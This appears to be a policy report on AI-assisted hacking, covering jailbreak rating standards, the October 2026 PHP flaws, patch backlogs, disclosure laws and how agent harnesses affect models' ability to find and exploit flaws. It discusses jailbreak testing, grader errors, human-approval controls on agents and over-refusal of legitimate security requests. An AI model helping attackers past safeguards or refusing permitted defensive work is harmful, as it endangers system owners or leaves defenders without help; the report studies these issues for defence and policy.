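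The zero is less certain than it looks because a single person read each reply once without recording the individual decisions, and nobody read the replies that the grader had marked as failures. Three other automated graders, using a published rubric, rated between 1.9 and 11.6 percent of Claude's replies as harmful, though all three still ranked GPT-4o as worse. Newer models had replaced both by mid-2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The main finding for policy is that a grader can be much more wrong about one model than about another, which makes rankings by jailbreak rate unreliable.

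The only errors the experiment found were false alarms, but the researchers cite other work in which small models that looked safe in simple tests turned out to be easy to jailbreak. Correcting for false alarms would therefore not be enough.

### What a shared standard would need

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each technique, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide what to make public. If this process had existed in June, Amazon could have sent its paper to them instead of the White House, and a neutral body would have made the comparison that Anthropic eventually made itself.

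CNAS would rate jailbreaks on universality, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people could obtain the technique, and depth. Depth means whether the technique works for a single exchange or throughout an agent's long task. The CJS scale has no separate factor for depth but probably should, since an intruder needs help over dozens of connected steps.

Testers would need a common way of measuring. In 2025 MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, proposed grading each model by how much its safety score falls under attack, using the same evaluators for every model. Using the same evaluators would have removed one flaw in the January experiment, where different models graded the two targets. But a shared grader could still mistake one company's style of refusal for compliance and grade its model unfairly, so people would have to read a sample of the replies.

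Someone would also have to maintain and update the list of public tools against which assessors measure capability gain. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an advanced skill today may be routine defensive practice later. Developers have a reason to be generous about what goes on the list, because every addition makes jailbreaks of their own models look less serious. That is a good argument for leaving the list to a public body.

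None of these proposals measures how many legitimate requests a safeguard blocks. A developer judged only on jailbreaks can improve its grade by refusing more requests, as Anthropic did in June, but this would also block more of defenders' legitimate requests. A standard could require developers to publish the share of harmless security requests that their models refuse, measured on a common test set.

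The government's response would have to depend on the rating. CNAS lists steps from patching the jailbreak, through limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access. In June, officials went almost straight to cutting off public access. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's stumbles over AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models but told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily improve security.

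### What restriction achieves once rivals catch up

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks within about three weeks of the Glasswing announcement. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 trail the best closed ones by only months. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting one model still delays particular exploits for particular products, but does much less to delay AI hacking in general.

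The paper also considers a good argument for restriction. Small models need elaborate software around them to find flaws, as the paper's own harness experiment suggests, and the typical criminal can't build it, so withholding the best model would stop most criminals. The paper's response is that the policy is aimed at states and organised gangs, which can build such software, and that anyone can use the software once somebody publishes it. This seems too dismissive, because ordinary criminals cause a great deal of damage, and delaying them by some months helps if defenders use the time to install patches.

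The delay helps most when defenders have the strong model and attackers don't, which was the purpose of Glasswing. For two weeks, the June directive instead took Mythos away from the defenders Anthropic had vetted, while criminals kept every other model they had been using. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. Some of them will presumably now prefer open-weight models, which nobody can switch off but which come without monitoring.

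Safeguards on a closed model have some value even when an equally good open model exists. The developer can still see what its customers do, ban attackers and warn their victims, and an attacker who moves to an open model has to pay for and set up computers. Refusing to write exploits for unverified customers makes sense while Fable writes better ones than any model a criminal can download. Once an open model catches up, the refusal mostly affects people who follow the rules, and the developer should start allowing such requests, as Anthropic already does for flaws that other models can find. Ransomware can stay blocked whatever rivals release, because refusing to write it barely hinders defenders.

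## Security standards for the software and organisations under attack

Rules that get patches written and installed still work where controls on the models fail, because a patch also protects against attackers who use stolen or open-weight models. The main constraint on these rules is labour, because AI has made flaws much easier to find while people still do most of the work of fixing them.

### From discovery to an installed patch

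Most security researchers follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret until a patch is ready:

1. A researcher finds a flaw, increasingly with an AI model's help, and checks that it is real.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, these are often volunteers.
3. The maintainers write and test a patch. Until they release it, everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo.
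4. The maintainers release the patch and publish an advisory. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to acknowledge a report quickly, promise only deadlines they can keep and move the discussion to a private channel. The maintainer and the reporter have to agree on the publication date. Reporters often set a time limit, such as Anthropic's 90 days, so that a maintainer can't ignore them indefinitely.

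Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. An owner's exposure window runs from when attackers have a usable exploit until that owner installs the patch. An embargo shortens the window by delaying its start, and automatic updates by ending it sooner.

WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency patch on 17 July 2026. Attackers were using the flaw it fixed about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The security company Tenable explains that WordPress had forced automatic updates on the affected sites it still supported. An administrator who waited to read the advisory would probably have updated after the attacks began.

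Even when a vendor patches a flaw soon after confirming it, attackers may have been exploiting it for weeks. cPanel makes software that hosting companies use to manage websites. It says in *CVE-2026-41940* that it fixed a login flaw in April, about 28 hours after confirming a report, and that over 98 percent of servers have since updated. But Webhosting.Today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) dates the first attacks to 23 February, 64 days before the fix. An industry source told the site that cPanel had received a report two weeks before the fix and replied that nothing was wrong.

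### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. In October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The developers had seen signs of one of the vulnerabilities in 2024. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, a Japanese account based on the developers' own statement, explains that a contractor noticed the problem while working through the results of a security audit. At the time, nobody knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the work stalled. The developers have since called this an organisational failure.

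The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026. OpenAI paid for it, and the researcher used its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*. On 11 August Calif reported that the old problem let an attacker run code, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported another route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported a further one on 18 September. People still contributed a good deal. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* said a human had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

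The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, but the embargo failed two days earlier. The timeline below draws on *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The last two entries draw on Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An attacker tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
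| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread on forums, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the fix and brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix, over six hours early |
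| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| 24 October | Decoy servers record the first confirmed break-in |
| 26 October | CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, lists the flaws as exploited |

Ordinary misunderstandings caused much of the damage. One of the people who posted the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant whose contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard had received the patch early so it could prepare. Its chief executive defended publishing the fix before the agreed time, but for those six hours attackers could study a fix that most owners couldn't yet install.

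The length of the exposure window depends on when attackers first had a working exploit, which is uncertain. Amazon's researchers could not tell whether the early attempts would have succeeded against real systems.

| Attackers' first working exploit | Window if the owner patched on 21 October | Window if the owner patched on 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October, the first recorded attempt | 4 days | 14 days |
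| 24 October, the first confirmed break-in | None | 7 days |

If the later start date is right, anyone who patched on the day of release did so three days before exploitation began. PHP's security team also favoured a late start, because it found no working exploit among those that circulated straight after the release.

Counts of attacks were a poor guide to the danger. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, reported millions of attempts, but about a third of the requests that Fastly studied were labelled by their senders as defensive checks. Webglobe, a hosting company, received thousands of suspicious requests and found that they were mostly scans for vulnerable servers. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. One campaign breached 25 servers in four countries,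 including three linked to a US government-affiliated organisation, according to *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (Tom's Guide). Investigators found Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi among the attackers' tools, but could not establish what AI had contributed.

The PHP case also weakens the argument for long embargoes. Within about five weeks, three teams with strong models found ways to exploit the flaws, which human experts had dismissed for years as impractical to attack. Criminals with similar models could have done the same. The fix came 71 days after Calif's report, well within a 90-day limit. It was partly luck that no attacker seems to have had a reliable exploit before then.

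### Whether maintainers can keep up

AI-assisted programmes are finding flaws much faster than open-source maintainers can fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). About five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixed flaws and another 2,096 that had been reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. The project had produced roughly 25,000 findings in all, most of which had not yet reached a maintainer.

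These counts miss fixes that maintainers release without an advisory. Many of the 25,000 findings will turn out to be duplicates, harmless or wrong, although outside firms confirmed 90.8 percent of the ones they checked. A study by the security company Tuskira, described in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), found that Glasswing reported about 25 verified flaws a day in the spring while maintainers fixed about 1.5. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within hours, so the delay came afterwards. Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

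Large companies cope better with reported flaws than small organisations do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for one release of its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Since July, its staff and contractors have published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

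Checking vulnerability reports takes most of the effort. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 led to a published flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Proving that something can't be exploited is often harder than proving that it can. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes the same load at curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February because so many were invented. Most reports are now competent, and each takes hours or days to assess. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, but reporters rarely send a fix.

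A company that runs a model over someone else's code could check for duplicates before reporting a flaw, and include a tested patch and a demonstration of the flaw with every report. No law requires these steps, but they seem inexpensive, and the company would then do more of the work it creates.

The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because attackers use very few of the flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But for the flaws that attackers do use, the median time from publication to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. Published flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, so the few that attackers use are also harder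 to pick out.

Tuskira estimates that large organisations take three to five months to install a fix after a vulnerability is privately reported. It sells security products, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Even if the true figure is half that, many organisations would still be installing the patch when the first attacks began.

### Duties on makers and operators

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most of the rest begin on 11 December 2027. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must:

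- send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA;
- send a fuller notice, covering the nature of the flaw and any fixes, within 72 hours;
- deliver a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Makers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security by the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the second notice. They must also tell affected users. The reporting duties cover products already on the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover.

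The duty starts only once a maker knows of an attack, so it would not have shortened the embargo on PHP2Shell. It would matter more for a firewall maker whose product contains PHP. Once that company learned of the October break-ins, it would have had a day to warn the authorities, and customers who hadn't realised that their firewall ran PHP would have heard about the break-ins. The PHP Foundation would probably count as an "open-source software steward", a category with lighter duties and no fines.

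The later duties could do more to shorten the time systems stay exposed. From December 2027, makers must ship products without known exploitable flaws, provide security updates for at least five years in most cases and, where suitable, turn on automatic updates by default. Automatic updates can reach most owners quickly, as they did with WordPress and cPanel.

Operators have separate duties under the NIS2 Directive, an EU law that covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and transport. They must manage risks through measures such as handling vulnerabilities, keeping backups and controlling access, and must report significant incidents on a similar timetable of 24 hours, 72 hours and a month. NIS2 sets no fixed deadline for installing patches. American federal agencies have had firmer deadlines since 2021, when CISA ordered civilian agencies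 to fix the flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. The catalogue is a sensible way to direct scarce labour because it contains only flaws that attackers are known to use, but an agency that waits for a listing starts late, as with the PHP flaw, which was listed five days after the patch.

The American counterpart for finding and fixing flaws, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, is voluntary. It grew out of the June executive order and opened on 14 July under the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) wants it to reduce duplicate scanning and send defenders a ranked list of what to fix. This would address the right problem if it also screened reports before they reached maintainers. But the launch announcement gave no figures, and Paubox's *White House launches AI-powered vulnerability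 coordination program* notes that officials had not disclosed the participating companies, the AI models or the ranking method. Gold Eagle publicly posts reported flaws and suggested remedies on a platform called VINCE, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. If it posted a flaw before the maker had a patch, attackers could learn of it while users were still exposed.

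### Governments that keep the flaws they receive

A government that collects reports of unpatched flaws could use them for its own hacking. China's rules on product vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require makers to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. This applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw or a patch exists. The rules also restrict researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker.

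*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rule probably explained a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days. The sharing is well documented, but the evidence that it leads to attacks is circumstantial, because neither source follows a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. The sharing also makes it awkward for maintainers to give a Chinese distributor an embargoed patch so that it can prepare, because the ministry may have the flaw two days later.

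Western governments are also tempted to keep software flaws for their own use. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw for years. Hackers published the agency's exploit in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to shut down computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The agency belongs to the Department of War, one of Gold Eagle's three sponsors, and Gold Eagle's launch announcement contained no promise that agencies would refrain from exploiting reported flaws.

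Security specialists raised this objection to the Cyber Resilience Act in a 2023 open letter, warning that dozens of agencies would have access to a live list of unpatched flaws. The Act carries much less risk than the Chinese rule because makers report only flaws that attackers already use, and the first notice needs few details. Teams that receive a report can also delay sharing it if that would be dangerous. Gold Eagle collects flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which are more useful to spies, but taking part is voluntary. A written ban on offensive use of submitted flaws, with an outside auditor, would make more companies willing to submit them.

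### Patches that cause outages

A patch can break the system it protects. Stricter input checks may reject data the system used to accept, and upgrading one component can force changes to several others. Tuskira found that organisations commonly test a patch to an ordinary software package for two to six weeks, and longer for embedded or regulated systems.

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within a week. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies found nothing to link the outages, though the director of national intelligence blamed patching for the one at the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler see the outages as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking things, but the evidence for this is limited.

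The PHP emergency led to deliberate outages. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix immediately. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline for a time, as did the Australian cyber agency's website, which carried its advice on the flaws.

A legal deadline of a few days for patching every critical flaw would therefore do harm, since most of these flaws will never be used in an attack. Tuskira suggests asking instead whether the vulnerable code runs, who can reach it, whether attackers are active and whether another defence already blocks them. A rule could require operators to answer these questions within a day and to patch at once only where the answers show a serious risk. Small organisations would need their hosting companies to do this for them.

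### Old and unmaintained systems

PHP's official fixes covered only versions 8.2 and newer. Protos reported that 27 percent of PHP sites still ran version 7 and 7.7 percent ran version 5, while Tom's Hardware reported that 73 percent of installations were past the end of their support. By either count, millions of sites depended on someone else to adapt the patch to older versions.

PHP's security team released minimal fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, and a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared them for versions back to 5.6. The hosting company Webglobe patched the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours and most of the older ones that evening. It spent the next day on versions so old that its staff had to write the fixes themselves. Webglobe's account is promotional, but it shows what a competent host can do. Forgotten sites on servers that nobody maintains don't get these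 fixes. PHP also runs inside network equipment and other devices, and Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* quotes a security specialist who expects unmaintained systems to be "targets for a long time".

Filtering companies can protect some old systems by blocking requests that look like a known attack. Cloudflare did this for all its customers, including those on free plans. These filters can miss new variants, and PHP's developers warned that only the patch was a complete fix.

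Security standards mostly improve systems that people will buy in the future. The Cyber Resilience Act's five years of updates will help protect a router sold in 2028, but not one from 2015 whose maker has closed. For older equipment like that, a duty on the operator is more useful, because the operator can disconnect it from the internet, put it behind a filter or replace it. NIS2 can push a hospital or a power company to do so, though replacement may take years. No comparable duty covers most small businesses and abandoned websites, and attackers will be able to search them for weaknesses with each new model that comes out.

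## How much of the hacking ability comes from the software around the model

Disclosure rules, weight security and access checks apply to AI models and the companies that develop them. Attackers also need a harness, which they can write themselves or download. How much a limit on harness design could achieve depends partly on how much of an agent's hacking ability comes from the harness. Published tests suggest that the harness supplies nearly all of the ability when the model is very small and much less when the model is strong. A good harness can still make a strong model more reliable and cheaper to run.

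### Nine planted flaws

Riegler and colleagues tested how much of a hacking result comes from the harness, the software around the model. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type, along with safe code that looked dangerous. They then used copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, to search the program for the flaws.

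The full pipeline combined the model with conventional code-checking tools and test inputs the researchers had prepared by hand. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes, but the tools and prepared inputs accounted for seven of them. The researchers then switched off the hand-built parts and counted only the model's own work. The model pointed to the right line of code for two flaws and correctly named the type of only one. None of the inputs it wrote made the program crash, so by that stricter test it found none of the nine. A report that the tiny model found every flaw would therefore credit it with work done by ordinary security software.

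The experiment covers a single program, and the researchers revised the pipeline through five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100 percent because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the code. Riegler and colleagues argue that tuning could not have created the gap between the pipeline and the model alone, since no amount of tuning would have helped the model on its own. But tuning probably raised the pipeline's score, so the gap would presumably be smaller on an unfamiliar program. The researchers did not test a larger model, and they do not claim that harnesses matter more than models. A frontier model might have found all nine flaws without the pipeline.

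### One model in many harnesses

*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentFlow, a system that improves harnesses automatically. AgentFlow runs a harness on a task, looks for signs of what went wrong, rewrites the harness and tries again. Using Claude Opus 4.6, its harness scored 84.3 percent on an 89-task benchmark of command-line work. According to Riegler and colleagues, publicly ranked harnesses scored from about 20 to 80 percent on the same benchmark with the model held fixed.

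The fourfold range mostly shows how much a poor harness can limit a model. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists eleven harnesses for Opus 4.6, and the lowest score is 60.9 percent, for Anthropic's own Claude Code. The second-best harness scored 81.4 percent, less than three percentage points below AgentFlow. The benchmark also covers general computer work, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking.

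The security company Alias Robotics ran a similar comparison in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), testing one mid-strength model in five harnesses on the same 33 hacking exercises. Individual harnesses solved between 7 and 15. Several harnesses working in parallel and sharing their findings solved 19 at a cost of $5,480, compared with $1,713 for the cheaper of the two harnesses that solved 15. The researchers chose a mid-strength model because they expected a frontier model to narrow the differences between harnesses.

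AgentFlow also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Google confirmed all ten. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. The search ran on 192 specialised chips for seven days, which is beyond most criminals but well within a state's means. The benchmark and Chrome tests used different models, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much the harness contributed.

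*Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) reports new flaws in widely used software, found with Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. It argues that the ability to find them lies partly in the harness, the software around the model. These finds weaken the idea that only a restricted frontier model can discover serious flaws. They are weaker evidence about turning flaws into working attacks. Even Kimi K3, a later model than the one AgentFlow used, never fully managed that on ExploitBench's browser flaws.

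### Strong models in simple harnesses

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview are the best evidence that the model matters more than the software around it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the program they wanted to check on an isolated computer and ran Claude Code with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The harness also sent different copies of the model to different files and had a final copy check the reports, but it contained far less built-in security knowledge than the pipeline in the planted-flaw experiment.

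The same researchers repeated an experiment in which a model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this task and attributes the improvement to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic benefits commercially from showing that its model is exceptional, but the British and American government tests of Kimi K3 also found large differences in models' ability to write exploits.

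In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, of the security company AISLE, disputed how special Mythos was, reporting that small open-weight models had recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system built around the model. Readers in the discussion thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had isolated the relevant code before giving it to the models. One reader calculated that the models had flagged a flaw in all 18 cases that contained one, but also in 12 of the 18 that did not.

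Isolating the code in advance removes a hard part of the job. In tests of *Ulysses* (2026), a harness for building exploits against web applications, the agent succeeded on 4 of 25 applications by itself and on 10 when told where the flaw was. Fort told critics in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no* that AISLE's full system had found six confirmed zero-days in curl after a Mythos scan had found one. This is better evidence for Fort's view than the small-model test, because nobody had picked out the code beforehand. But it only concerns finding flaws, and the largest differences between models are in exploiting them.

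### How to divide a score

Testers have to change either the model or the software around it, and hold the other fixed, to measure what each contributes. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older hacking system with a newer one that solved all three targets, including two that the older system never finished. But the model, harness, autonomy and memory all changed together, so the researchers could not tell which change caused the improvement.

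In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the model and the harness separately, running five published harnesses with several models on 104 web hacking challenges. These are the results for two of the harnesses with an older and a newer OpenAI model.

| Challenges completed | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT harness | 27% | 42% |
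| VulnBot harness | 39% | 45% |

Replacing both the model and the harness raises the score by 18 points, from 27 to 45 percent. If the harness changes first, it adds 12 points and the newer model then adds 6. If the model changes first, it adds 15 points and the harness then adds only 3. The harness therefore accounts for two-thirds or one-sixth of the improvement, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders is a sensible convention and gives the harness 7.5 points and the model 10.5, but it doesn't change the fact that either change would fix some of the same failures.

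The harness's share tends to fall as models improve because harness builders often compensate for a model's weaknesses. Early models had short memories and little knowledge of security tools, so builders added summaries and instructions and divided the work between several agents. GPT-5 needed less of this help. Across the five harnesses, scores ranged from 27 to 39 percent with GPT-4o and from 40 to 49 percent with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues say the gap between the best and worst harness shrank by about half, which is true relative to the scores, but in points it fell only from 12 to 9.

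Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found a similar pattern on 30 challenges from the same collection. A simple harness solved 9 with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Adding agents to plan the attack and check each action left the GPT-5 total at 19, but the number solved in all three attempts rose from 12 to 16 and the average cost fell from $0.90 to $0.59. An attacker who needs an agent to work reliably would still gain from the added agents.

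The total of 19, which Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also reached, may not be the limit of what the models could do. Deng and colleagues built a new harness that completed up to 91 percent of the full collection with Opus 4.5, compared with 60 percent for the best older harness. The total of 19 came from a different set of challenges, so the comparison is loose, and Deng's team was testing its own product. But the result suggests that all the older harnesses may have shared a weakness. Deng's team had studied 200 failed runs and attributed 58 percent of the failures to poor planning or losing track of earlier findings, which better tools did not fix. A harness that helps with a problem newer models still have can remain valuable.

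Differences between harnesses also shrink when a test is too easy, because a better harness can add little once every combination of model and harness solves most of the tasks. On a revised version of the benchmark that AgentFlow used, Terminal-Bench lists Fable 5 at 83.1 percent in Claude Code and 80.4 percent in a plainer harness, and GPT-5.5 at 83.4 and 78.2 percent in two harnesses. The same harness might matter much more against a well-defended network, where the model would otherwise fail.

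How much of the success is credited to the model or the harness also depends on which models and harnesses are compared. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The model explained 2.7 percent of the variation in success and the harness 0.3 percent, while differences between tasks explained 32 percent. The three models were all recent and ran at their highest settings, and adding a much weaker one would probably have increased the model's share. The harness did affect cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of up to fortyfold in tokens per solved task, even though success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points. An attacker who halves the cost of each attempt can target twice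 as many victims on the same budget.

Models can now improve harnesses themselves, which makes it harder to tell whether a score reflects the model's skill or the harness builder's. In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.6 repeatedly revise a harness for telling flawed code from its repaired version. The finished harness raised the score of Opus 5, a newer and stronger model, by 14.7 points on code that neither model had seen during the revisions. The paper also cites research in which gains from automated revision largely disappeared on new tasks. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the GPT-6 models built or repaired their own tools during the attack, so their ability included some of what a human harness builder once supplied.

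### What each reading means for regulation

If most of the ability comes from the model, regulators should concentrate on verifying who can use it, protecting its weights and testing it before an open release, because the model is the part attackers would find hardest to replace. Limits on harness design would do little to reduce an agent's skill, since attackers could get much the same ability with a general coding tool and a short request. Such limits could still slow attacks, for example by requiring a person to approve each step.

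If most of the ability comes from the harness, restricting one model does less to stop attackers, because they can partly compensate by putting a better harness around a weaker model. A safety test can also become outdated without any change to the model. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model after testing shows that it cannot break into a typical office network. If somebody later releases a harness that lets it do so, the company cannot withdraw the model. Regulating harness builders would then address an important source of the danger, but the rule would be hard to enforce because anyone can write and share a harness.

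The evidence suggests that the harness matters more for finding flaws than for writing exploits. Models differ enormously at writing exploits, so restricting the strongest ones can still delay attackers at that task. Weaker models in good harnesses already find flaws well enough that restricting one model achieves much less. Harness quality also affects how soon an open model becomes useful to criminals. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but the gap could be shorter for attackers with better harnesses than AISI used.

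Regulators need to know which harness, meaning the software around the model, produced a reported score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. A developer that wanted to keep a model below a danger threshold could test it in a poor harness and report the result truthfully. Testing in a single good harness would not fully solve this problem, because the same change of harness can help one model and hinder another, as *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports. Testers should therefore try several harnesses, including the best ones that attackers can download, and repeat the tests when better ones appear. For open-weight models, they should do as much of this as possible before release.

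## Whether restricting the design of AI agents would reduce attacks

Restricting agent design could mean several very different rules, most of which bind people who aren't attacking anyone. A good harness does help attackers, but those who write or download their own control its code, so they can remove any limits built into it.

| Restriction | Whom it would bind | Effect on a deliberate attacker | Cost to defenders |
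|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomy or running time | Companies that sell agents | Very small: the attacker restarts the agent | Very small, for the same reason |
| Required human approval | Companies that sell agents, and organisations that use them | Large if the agent must ask often and the attacker can't remove the check; otherwise small | Slower response to intrusions |
| Narrow permissions and network allowlists (lists of the only addresses an agent may contact) | Organisations that run agents | None on the attacker's own agent, but they limit what a hijacked agent can do | Setup work, and jobs that fail when something is missing from the list |
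| Tamper-resistant logs | Organisations that run agents | None during the attack; they help investigators afterwards | Storage, and more sensitive data to protect |
| Agent identifiers | Companies that run agents, and websites that check them | Small unless websites refuse agents without one | Less privacy for users |
| Confining offensive agents to audited test networks | AI developers and security firms | Keeps the best offensive agents from attackers, unless they leak | No tests of live systems |
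| Bans on publishing offensive harnesses | Authors and code-hosting sites | Delays unskilled attackers | Small security teams lose free tools |

### Time limits and human approval

AI companies could limit how long the agents they sell may run, but this would do little to hinder either attackers or defenders. An eight-hour limit would have interrupted GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically needed 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network. But both sides can use software that saves an agent's notes and starts a new session, as the framework in the Chinese espionage campaign did.

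Requiring human approval could slow an attacker much more, depending on how often the agent has to ask. OpenAI's models took roughly 17,000 actions in the July attack on Hugging Face. At 10 seconds per approval, a person would need about 47 hours to approve them all. Approving five main steps at ten minutes each would take less than an hour. The espionage group chose to work in roughly that way.

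Requiring agents to get frequent approval would slow defenders too. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's researchers saw 27 events in 23 seconds during one use of ARTEX, a free harness that many attackers have adopted since August 2026. A defender's agent that had to ask before blocking each connection would fall far behind.

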